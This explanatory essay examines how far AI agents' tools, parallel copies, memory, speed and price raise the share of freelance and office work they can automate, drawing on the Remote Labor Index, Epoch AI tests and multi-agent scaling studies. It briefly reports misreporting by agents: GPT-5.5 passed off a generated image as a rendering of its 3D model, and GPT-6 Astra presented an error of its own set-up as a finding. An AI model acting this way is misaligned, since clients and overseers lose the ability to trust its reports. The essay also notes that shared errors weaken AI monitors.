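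The missing advantage in that case was tool access. Describing how a person had done the task didn't help the agent, probably because it already knew the procedure but couldn't carry it out. With the bills, the same kind of description led the agent to look at them one at a time, as the person had, and get the amounts right. So the two failures, which a client would see as equally bad, had different causes, and only the first involved a structural advantage.

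### What is left of the speed after review

The freelancers who delegated everything lost time to checking, and GDPval, the OpenAI test described earlier, shows how large that loss can be. GPT-5 produced drafts about 90 times as fast as the experts worked, but once an expert had reviewed every draft and redone those worse than expert work, the saving was only 11% in time and 15% in money. With GPT-4o, the same process cost more than using an expert alone and took about an hour longer per task on average. Drafting was a tiny part of the total time and cost for either model, so GPT-5 turned the loss into a saving only because its drafts beat the expert's work more often.

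These averages assume that the buyer sends everything to the model. A buyer who knew which tasks suited it would do better.

### Whole freelance projects

GDPval covers kinds of task that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) argue in *Remote Labor Index* that success on these tasks does not show whether an agent could take on a complete project. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to measure whether agents can do so. It has 240 projects in 23 categories of freelance work, including architecture, animation, audio, product design and data analysis. One project is to redraw a client's engagement ring in three dimensions with a different stone. Another is to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care firm, set to a voice-over the client supplied.

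Most of the projects came from Upwork freelancers who sold the researchers examples of past work. Each consists of a brief, the input files and the finished product the professional delivered. By the professionals' account, the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because some large projects took over 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

Trained evaluators and subject experts read the brief, open both deliverables and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version and whether it meets the brief as well as the professional's does. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's version passes.

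The verdict does not depend on price or speed. An ordinary freelancer would not score 100%, because the comparison is always with work that had already succeeded, and a second freelancer with the same brief might fail some of these projects.

The Index also leaves out work that can't be packaged in this way, such as projects that require talking to people or take time to show results, like improving a website's search ranking. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect agents to become more useful in practice as scores on the Index rise. But they think its tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that agents could do a whole digital profession. Freelancers spend part of the week finding out what clients want, but for the Index's tasks somebody had already done that and written it down.

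When the Index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. *Beyond the Hype*, a United Nations University article, gives 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a jump in July 2026, with 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

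The first reports of Fable 5's result, including one in the newsletter Import AI (2026), gave 16.1%. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), explains that American export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, and that the rate would be 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all the others. The current figure of 15.8% is 38 successes out of 240, compared with six for Manus. With a sample of this size, it could be off by about five percentage points in either direction, much less than the rise from Manus's result.

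Fable 5 was the best agent in that round, but its ring had crude, rounded prongs that no jeweller would accept. GPT-5.5 faked one of its deliverables. The brief asked for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5's 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead.

### What an attempt may cost

In the July tests, the agents GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could each spend up to $50 per project. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 because its developer charges more per token, the small unit of text by which AI companies bill. The Center for AI Safety chose these limits to keep too many projects from running out of money. Agents could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with over 30 professional programs and, where a task needed it, a powerful graphics chip.

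If an agent's attempt and the check on it together cost more than the limit given by the adoption rule, the buyer would do better to hire a freelancer directly. The last two columns of the table apply each agent's overall automation rate to a median-priced project and an average-priced one.

| Agent | Automation rate | Spending limit | Most an attempt and check may cost, $200 project | Most an attempt and check may cost, $633 project |
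|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $13 | $40 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $17 | $53 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $32 | $100 |

An agent that used its whole budget would lose the client money in nearly every case, even if checking its work were free. The exception is Opus 4.8 on the larger project, which would leave about $3 to pay for checking. Real buyers would do better, because the agents spent less than the limit on many projects and a sensible client wouldn't give them jobs at which they always fail. But the price gap has narrowed since the 16-task study, where agents cost less than a tenth of what the professionals charged. At its budget limit, Fable 5 costs three-quarters as much as the median freelancer.

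Mazeika and colleagues have a measure of savings that avoids this problem by assuming it away. "Autoflation" is the percentage fall in the cost of all the projects when each one goes to the cheapest successful worker:

1 − Σ min(cost of the person, cost of the cheapest successful agent) / Σ cost of the person.

If every agent fails, a freelancer does the project at the usual price. Suppose there are ten projects at $200 each, and an agent that charges $10 per attempt succeeds on one of them. Counting only the successful attempt, the bill falls from $2,000 to $1,810, an autoflation of 9.5%. But a real client doesn't know beforehand which project the agent will get right, so they would pay $100 for ten attempts and $1,800 for freelancers to do the other nine projects. That brings the bill to $1,900, and checking the agent's work at $10 per project would use up the rest of the saving.

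Using AI to check the work more cheaply doesn't yet solve this problem. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would, and set its threshold to match human verdicts on four earlier agents. The judge accepted far too much of the newer work, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. People had therefore rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects it approved. To catch the fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D model and look at its shape, and using that kind of software is one of the things agents do worst. The automated judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a client choose an agent, but not decide whether to pay for a particular project.

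### Why longer projects were not harder

In programming, agents tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so evaluators summarise a model's ability as the length of task it can reliably complete. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects in the Remote Labor Index by how long the professionals had taken, success rates stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer.

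The time a project takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent. A skilled person can sometimes transcribe a piece of music or test a fast-moving video game quickly, but agents couldn't do either. Digital art and code can take a person hours, yet agents sometimes finished them in minutes. In a mix of such projects, there is no reason to expect the ones that take people longer to be harder for agents.

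Agents did as well on a project that took a professional 50 hours as on one that took five, but this is weak evidence of stamina because the professional's hours are a poor guide to how long the agent worked. An agent that draws a detailed illustration with one short program, for example, has not shown that it can keep working for a week.

A success rate that doesn't fall with project length makes longer projects more attractive to buyers. An attempt with a 15.8% chance of success is worth $32 on a $200 project and $1,580 on a $10,000 one. Computing and checking costs would have to grow as fast as the freelancer's price to cancel this out. Agents might therefore become worth trying on large projects before small ones, if clients can tell within a reasonable time whether the work is good.

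### An office tests agents on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has run a similar test on its own staff's work. In February 2026 one of its researchers tried to get AI to do his job, and the AI failed every task. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* on a larger test in October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and experiment planning. Each model received roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt without human help.

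The two best-performing models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, write that a manager would have rejected or sent back all of their work. The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A reader who saw only the write-up would have drawn a false conclusion, because the mistake could be found only by inspecting the experiment's set-up.

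An agent can score 65% and still have a success rate of zero, because the client needs all the requirements met together. Suppose a project has ten requirements and an agent meets each one independently with the same probability. At 69% each, it delivers a complete project about 2.5% of the time, and at 83%, about 16% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent or equally hard, but the example shows how a moderate improvement in the work can raise the automation rate sixfold. Further large jumps are possible, since at 93% about half of the projects would pass.

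Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI has partly automated that step in its daily work. Earlier models could presumably also draw a chart faster than an employee, but the staff handed the task over only when the charts became good enough.

Dropping the task also affects how to read the result, because a test that discards whatever agents can do will keep showing that they fail, however much work has moved to them. This matters for the November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), in which again none of six models met the employee standard. The finding is good evidence that these models could not replace a whole member of staff at Epoch AI, but weaker evidence about how many hours of work the staff still had to do themselves.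 A single organisation also set the tasks and wrote the requirements, so an office with lower standards or more routine work might have handed over more.

### Better work, or the same work faster and cheaper?

The judges for the Remote Labor Index ignore time and cost, so agents could have raised their score only by delivering better files. The agents of October 2025 were already software that could use tools and run at any hour, in as many copies as anyone would pay for, but the judges accepted their work on only six projects.

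Structural advantages may still have helped indirectly, by improving the files the agents produced. Fable 5 leads the Manus of 2025 by 32 projects and Opus 4.8 by 18. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 came from the same company and ran in the same scaffold, so most of the 18-project gap probably reflects a more capable model. Some doubt remains because Fable 5 could spend three times as much, although the Center for AI Safety raised the limit to offset higher prices, not to buy extra work. The other 14 projects separate Opus 4.8 from Manus. That gain came with both newer models and a changed scaffold, in which a second agent criticised the work and sent it back, and the published scores don't separate the two effects.

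Sending work back for revision is one way to get better quality from cheap labour. A freelancer would raise the price or leave after repeated rounds with a hostile critic, whereas an agent continues until the budget runs out. If the critic notices the faults, tirelessness and low running costs can therefore contribute to a higher automation rate, even though the rate measures neither.

Some of the newest models lose much of their speed and price advantage in this way. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on a leading collection of AI tests, and took over four minutes to begin its answer. The tasks differ from those in the Carnegie Mellon and Stanford study, so the resemblance to the professionals' $24.79 is a coincidence, but $26.54 is far more than the $0.94 that the cheapest agent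 there cost. O'Shei recommends such a model for overnight work, such as reading legal documents, where nobody is waiting for the answer. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a fast mode generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly, at $16 per million tokens of input instead of $8.

Better work doesn't always take longer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on simulated computer-screen tasks at about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Because quality and speed improved together, comparing the two models can't show which advantage would win over a buyer.

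The removal test gives a clearer answer for the projects in the Index. If Fable 5 had taken a week over each project, or charged as much as the freelancer, the judges would have passed the same 38 files. If its work had been no better than that of the agents a year earlier, a lower price would not have changed the judges' decisions. Quality decided whether the work was acceptable. Speed and price would then influence which of two acceptable offers a client chose, but the Index has no data on that choice.

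Real clients may also accept worse work when it costs less, as Schneier and Sanders argue. To test this, researchers would have to offer clients a choice between a rough version for $20 and a professional one for $200. A couple with an heirloom ring would probably refuse the crude prongs at any price, but the tree-care firm might be happy with a clumsy advertisement at a tenth of the cost. An animator would then lose the job to an agent even though the agent's work had failed on the Index.

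## Experiments that vary the number of agents

An agent that completes one in six freelance projects might do better if many copies worked together. A client can put a thousand copies on a job almost as easily as one, and several research groups have measured how much adding agents helps. Most of their experiments keep the model fixed and vary only the number of agents and how they work together, so the gains come from parallelism rather than a better model. None of the experiments includes a human team of the same size, and they can't separate parallelism from copyability because nearly all the agents are copies of one model.

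### Ten attempts and one winner

Agents can split a job into parts, as when twenty of them read one contract each. They can each attempt the whole job, so the buyer can keep the best result. They can also check one another's work.

The value of repeated attempts is easy to calculate if they are independent. When each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

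1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Claude Fable 5 has a 15.8% success rate on the Remote Labor Index. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 58% of the time, and at least one of ten would succeed 82% of the time.

The client still has to find the good file among the ten, and picking one at random brings the chance back to 15.8%. Suppose an automatic judge approves every good file but also a fifth of the bad ones, and the client takes the first file it approves. Out of 100 files, the judge approves about 16 good and 17 bad files, so an approved file is good only 48% of the time. Ten attempts would give the client a good file 47% of the time, and a hundred attempts would raise this only to 48%. With a perfect judge, a hundred attempts would make success almost certain.

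Voting is a common substitute for a judge, but it can reject correct answers that some models in the group chose. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), at least one of 15 models chose the correct answer on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, which was lower than the best single model's 90.5%.

### A lead agent with helpers

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product that splits up research questions. A lead agent plans the search and usually starts three to five helpers at once. Each helper searches in its own context window and sends back a condensed report. The lead then writes the answer or decides to search further. On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as helpers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to name every board member of the information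 technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the work and found them, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed.

Anthropic's single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its teams used about fifteen times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. On a public test of finding obscure information online, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Part of the team's 90.2% gain may therefore come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work.

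Even so, a team can be cheaper when checking is expensive. If we treat the gain as a rise in the success rate, the team succeeds 1.9 times as often and costs 3.75 times as much to run. By the formula for the cost per accepted task, the team is cheaper once a check costs more than about twice as much as a single agent's attempt. For an agent that costs $2.39 to run, that is about $5, or seven and a half minutes of a checker's time at $40 an hour.

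Anthropic warned that few jobs with many dependencies suited teams of agents, and that most programming had fewer parts that agents could do in parallel than research did.

### The same budget for one agent or several

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave each team of agents the same tools, instructions and total computing budget as the single agent it was compared with, to try to remove the effect of extra computation. They first published the study in December 2025 and have since extended it to 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They tested four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked independently and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In the second, the agents worked under a lead. In the third, they debated as equals, and in the fourth, they had a lead but could also communicate directly with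 one another.

| Kind of task | One agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

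Across all tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3%. The financial tasks were easy to divide, because one agent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and it used its budget on messages about these pointless subtasks.

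The independent agents did worst overall, with a success rate of 37.0% against 46.6% for one agent, as one would expect when nobody chooses the best of their answers. The share of tasks that failed therefore rose from 53% to 63%. The study also reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, but this figure is an estimate, based on the agents' records, of the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in failed tasks.

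The best-supported pattern in the study is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks, because there is less left to gain and they still have to coordinate. The number of exchanges also grows faster than the team. By extrapolation, ten agents would need about 157 exchanges, compared with seven for one agent. At the study's average budget of 4,800 tokens, that leaves about 30 tokens per exchange, hardly more than a sentence. But a firm can buy more tokens, so a result at a fixed budget shows whether a team uses its budget efficiently, not how much it could achieve with a larger one. The teams also had at most nine members, and two of the six benchmarks used only 20 tasks each.

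### Many small teams against one big one

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested budgets of up to 100 agents working for 12 hours each. The 12 tasks included speeding up code for graphics chips, writing formal proofs and exploiting flaws in a web browser. A program scored every attempt, so the best one was easy to identify. The researchers compared 100 separate agents, one team of 100 and ten teams of ten. Team members could post notes in a shared forum but had no roles or manager.

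Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. When the task was to turn a difficult mathematical proof into a form a computer can check, the best separate agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8. The ten teams also beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers tried one. On all four, the team of 100 did worse than a team of 64.

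Wang and colleagues explain this with a model in which scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best of *N* attempts is then

μ + σ*a*_*N*,

where *a*_*N* is about 1.5 for ten attempts and 2.5 for a hundred. Ten times as many attempts therefore add only one standard deviation to the best score. On a task of classifying the points in a network, one agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the expected best of 100 is about 82. A team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the expected best of ten teams is about 92. A single large team gets no such bonus, because there is only one result to choose from.

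Using more agents sometimes made up for a weaker model. At equal cost, teams running a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, beat the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks.

The best size for a team depends on how much its members get in one another's way. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when about eight worked together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of 10 to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building an online fantasy game. With the older models, the share of proposed code changes that were added to the game fell steeply as groups grew, because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview mostly avoided conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. Only agents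 running Claude Sonnet 5 shared files and still had a high rate of accepted changes. Every game was bad, with a baffling interface and a steep learning curve, so even the agents that coordinated better lacked judgement about what makes a game enjoyable.

In a search for security flaws, a group of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 in 15 open-source projects, using 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each searching its own part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. But about half of the group's finds were outside the core code, which the separate agents were not allowed to leave. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. The two methods had only 12 finds in common, so running both was better than choosing one.

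### Agents that check each other

Most jobs have no scoring program, so agents have to judge one another's work. The gains from this are small so far. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), agents that debated their answers scored 1.3 percentage points higher than one model that answered repeatedly and took a vote, using a comparable amount of computing. A system that combined answers from several models gained 2.7 points.

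Discussion can also lose information. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to make a choice, such as which candidate to hire, and spread the facts among them. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one member favoured the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Human committees also tend to settle on what everyone already knows. A firm that runs one agent instead of a committee avoids this mistake, as long as the facts fit in one context window.

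### A thousand agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

Mathematical proofs can be checked unusually strictly in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A computer checks every step, so people can rely on the result without reading the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, but nobody had translated a complete proof into Lean until August 2026, when dozens of agents did so in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the agents wrote 13 million lines.

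A project led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London had been working towards the same goal since 2024. In *FLT* (2026), a post on the blog Xena, Buzzard conceded that Anthropic had reached it first, by an older route than his. The agents relied partly on people's earlier work, adapting 106 files from Buzzard's project and a related one, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

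Three months later, 1,000 agents did the same in 28.7 hours (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). One agent led the other 999, and no researcher directed them. They used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. Imperatrice (2026), in *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème*, points out that the agents checked a known proof, not a new one.

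The second run was about nine times as fast as the first and had somewhere between ten and forty times as many agents. It also used a newer model, wrote only a third as many tokens, and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the August agents had already proved. If writing fewer tokens accounts for a factor of three in speed, the extra agents and the other changes together account for only another factor of three.

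Machine-checked proof suits parallel work for several reasons. A large theorem breaks down into thousands of smaller statements (29,511 in the August proof). Once the team has settled what a statement says, an agent can use it in another proof before anyone has proved it. In August, each statement and its proof had a separate file, so agents rarely edited the same text. Lean also rejected bad proofs without using any reviewer's time, so a failed attempt wasted computing but couldn't put an unnoticed error into the finished proof.

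Lean does not check whether a statement is worth trying to prove. In the August run, other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones early. One agent noticed that a lemma estimated to take "days" depended on a theorem expected to take months.

The agents also needed somewhere to record the state of the project, because early attempts at the August proof failed when they lost track of it. Before the November run, Martin and colleagues put teams of 100 agents on one shared computer, and more than half of those runs ran out of memory, disk space or processing power and had to stop or restart. They therefore gave each of the 1,000 agents in the November run its own virtual machine. That run is the clearest case in these experiments where copyability matters, because no university could hire 999 equally trained specialists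 for just over a day.

### Working faster and adding workers

Forecasters who study AI research distinguish between speeding up researchers and adding more of them. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a serial labour acceleration of four means that AI helps a company as much as if all its employees worked four times as fast. A parallel labour acceleration of four means that AI helps as much as having four times as many employees with the same mix of skills. Redwood Research considers parallel acceleration much less useful than serial acceleration.

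This is probably because research proceeds in sequence. A scientist designs each experiment after seeing the result of the last one, so four scientists can't run four successive experiments at the same time. If half of a project must happen in sequence, then by Amdahl's law, quadrupling the number of workers speeds it up by a factor of 1.6, while quadrupling each worker's speed speeds it up by a factor of four.

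AI research also needs computing for experiments, and faster employees don't supply it. As a rough estimate, Redwood Research takes the rate of progress in AI research and development as

(serial labour)^0.55 × (computing)^0.45.

Four times the serial labour with the same computing power then gives about 2.15 times the research progress. About a third of overall AI progress comes from larger training runs, which the extra labour doesn't affect, so AI as a whole would advance about 1.75 times as fast. If four times as many workers are worth only 1.6 times the serial labour, as in the half-sequential project, the formula gives about 1.3 times the research progress and 1.2 times the overall progress. The exponents are guesses, and Redwood Research also considers labour exponents of 0.3 or 0.7 plausible.

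In experiments, however, current agents make poor use of extra time. On the network task, Wang and colleagues doubled an agent's working time from 6 to 12 hours, and its average score rose only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents that worked together for 6 hours scored 5.4 points more than one did in the same time. *WybeCoder* (2026) tested agents on computer-verified programming and found that, after about 22 calls to the model, starting a second copy improved results more than continuing with the first. For a team that shared its progress, this point came only at around 1,200 calls. A human researcher given twice as much time would probably use it better than the lone agents did, so the advantage of serial speed may grow as agents get better at long projects.

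*AIRA_2* (2026), a study of agents that do machine-learning research, gives time and numbers equal standing. Its formula for the score, out of 100, is

*P* = 100*g*/(*g* + 1), with *g* = α log(γ*t* + 1) log(β*N* + 1),

where *N* is the number of agents, *t* is the running time and the Greek letters are constants fitted to the data. Because of the logarithms, each doubling of either quantity eventually adds about the same amount to *g*, and a given rise in *g* adds less to the score when the score is already high. Extra agents therefore help little when they have almost no time, and little again when one agent with plenty of time has nearly solved the problem.

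A buyer can also pay for speed directly. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the model's fast mode a very good deal at double the usual price. Splitting a job among several agents would cost nothing extra if the job divided perfectly, but nearly four times as much with the overhead of Anthropic's research teams. The fast mode is therefore the better buy for a job with many dependent steps.

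### Copies that make the same mistakes

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that an agent that has failed a project once is no more likely to fail it on the next attempt. Suppose instead that Fable 5 succeeded on 47% of attempts at a third of the projects and always failed on the rest, which would also give its 15.8% success rate. Ten attempts would then produce a success on 33% of projects, rather than the 82% the formula gives, and a thousand attempts would do no better.

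Models from different companies fail in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one dataset, where random guessing would give 33%. On another dataset the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On one question about Colombian law, the models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

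An older test, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions out of about 12,000 that all 37 models got wrong. If each model had missed half the questions independently, all 37 would have missed the same one about once in 137 billion questions. Shared errors are more likely when some questions are harder than others, but the projects a client sends to ten copies of one agent also vary in difficulty.

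These studies compare different models on exam questions, so they don't measure how often copies of one model fail together on a long job. Anthropic has some evidence that copies make similar choices. When 30 agents started on the fantasy game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents could build anything impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to one another.

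Shared mistakes also weaken AI reviewers, including any that a firm uses to keep its agents under control. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same developer, because a judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it made the same mistake. A firm can reduce the problem by using a reviewer from another developer, but the best models also make the most similar errors. Lean and the scoring programs avoid the problem because they don't rely on a model's judgment, but few projects in the Remote Labor Index come with such a check.

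## Experiments that vary tools, memory, running time and speed

A second copy of an agent has the same tools, memory and speed as the first, so experiments on team size can't show what each of these is worth. Researchers can vary them without changing the model, because they belong to the software and hardware around it. Several experiments do this for tools and memory. Only a few vary running time, and most of the research instead measures how long a task an agent can handle. The best evidence on speed is what companies charge for it.

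### The same model with fewer tools

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 real bugs to fix in open-source software. When the model received files that were probably relevant and had to answer at once, it fixed 2.7% of the bugs. With an ordinary command line, where it could open files, run the program and try again, it fixed 11.0%. With commands designed for language models, including an editor that refused changes with syntax errors, it fixed 18.0%.

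The rise from 2.7% to 11.0% reflects two changes, because the command line also gave the model a working loop. The rise from 11.0% to 18.0% comes from better tools alone. Tool access therefore raises *p*, the success rate in the adoption rule, as well as saving the labour of moving work between programs. In an experiment that compares a whole agent with a person, that gain in *p* would count as quality.

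Web search and code also help models answer questions that require no action. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions on subjects from chemistry to law. OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-5 answered 24.8% correctly without tools and 35.2% with them. Some of the gain may be spurious, since a model with web search may find the exam's questions online.

The effect of a full desktop is harder to isolate. For the July 2026 tests on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety started with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. It added a tool that takes a screenshot, clicks or types, and takes another screenshot, so the agents could operate more than 30 professional programs, such as Blender for 3D models, Audacity for sound and MuseScore for sheet music. It also added the critic agent, which sent work back for revision, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their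 own work. The Center reports that the critic improved the results, but not by how much.

The new set-up was introduced together with new models. Claude Opus 4.6 had passed on ten projects in an earlier set-up, and Opus 4.8 passed on 20 in the new one. Separating the effect of the model from that of the set-up would require running both models in both set-ups, but the published results cover only two of those four combinations. If Opus 4.6 also passed on 20 projects in the new set-up, the newer model would have added nothing. A further run without the critic would then show whether the desktop mattered.

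### What an agent can find again

A model's weights don't retain every detail of its training data, so its reliability depends heavily on whether it declines to answer when it lacks a fact. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, measures how often they guess on questions they can't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If a clerk's agent got 100 factual questions and couldn't answer 40 of them correctly, it would give about 24 wrong answers at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate and about two at Gemini 4 Argon's.

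These figures compare different models, so they don't isolate the effect of memory. They do show that the rate of guessing varies among the four models, even though all have the same kind of imperfect memory. The rate also matters for agents with good files, because an agent that guesses instead of recognising a gap in its knowledge won't look the fact up. A model with a low rate may still know little, because it could avoid guessing by declining to answer.

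Models don't always use the text in their context window, even though it is there word for word. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave GPT-3.5-Turbo 20 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question. The model answered correctly 75.8% of the time when that document came first and 53.8% when it was in the middle. With no documents, it answered correctly 56.1% of the time from its weights alone.

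*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that share no key words with the answer. For example, the text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, which is in Dresden, and the question asks who has been to Dresden. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts but 69.7% on texts of 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its context window. Newer models probably do better. A person searching the same text for "Dresden" would also miss the answer, but the models' advantage over an office worker is still smaller than the idea of perfect recall suggests.

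An AI agent needs external storage to remember anything from one session to the next. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether chat assistants could answer questions about a user's earlier conversations. GPT-4o answered about 92% correctly when it could read the whole history at once, while ChatGPT, running on the same model but relying on its own memory feature, answered about 58% correctly. The gap comes from what the system saved and retrieved, so a better memory system could close it without any change to the model.

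On the job, memory can favour human workers over AI agents. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, points out in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity with the project. An agent with no record of these starts every task like a new employee. To keep its comparison fair, METR hires people who are also new to the tasks.

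### How long a task an agent can finish

METR measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs for it. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies, which takes a programmer about eight hours. METR runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person *t* hours, the agent's predicted chance of success is

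1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
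|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
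| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

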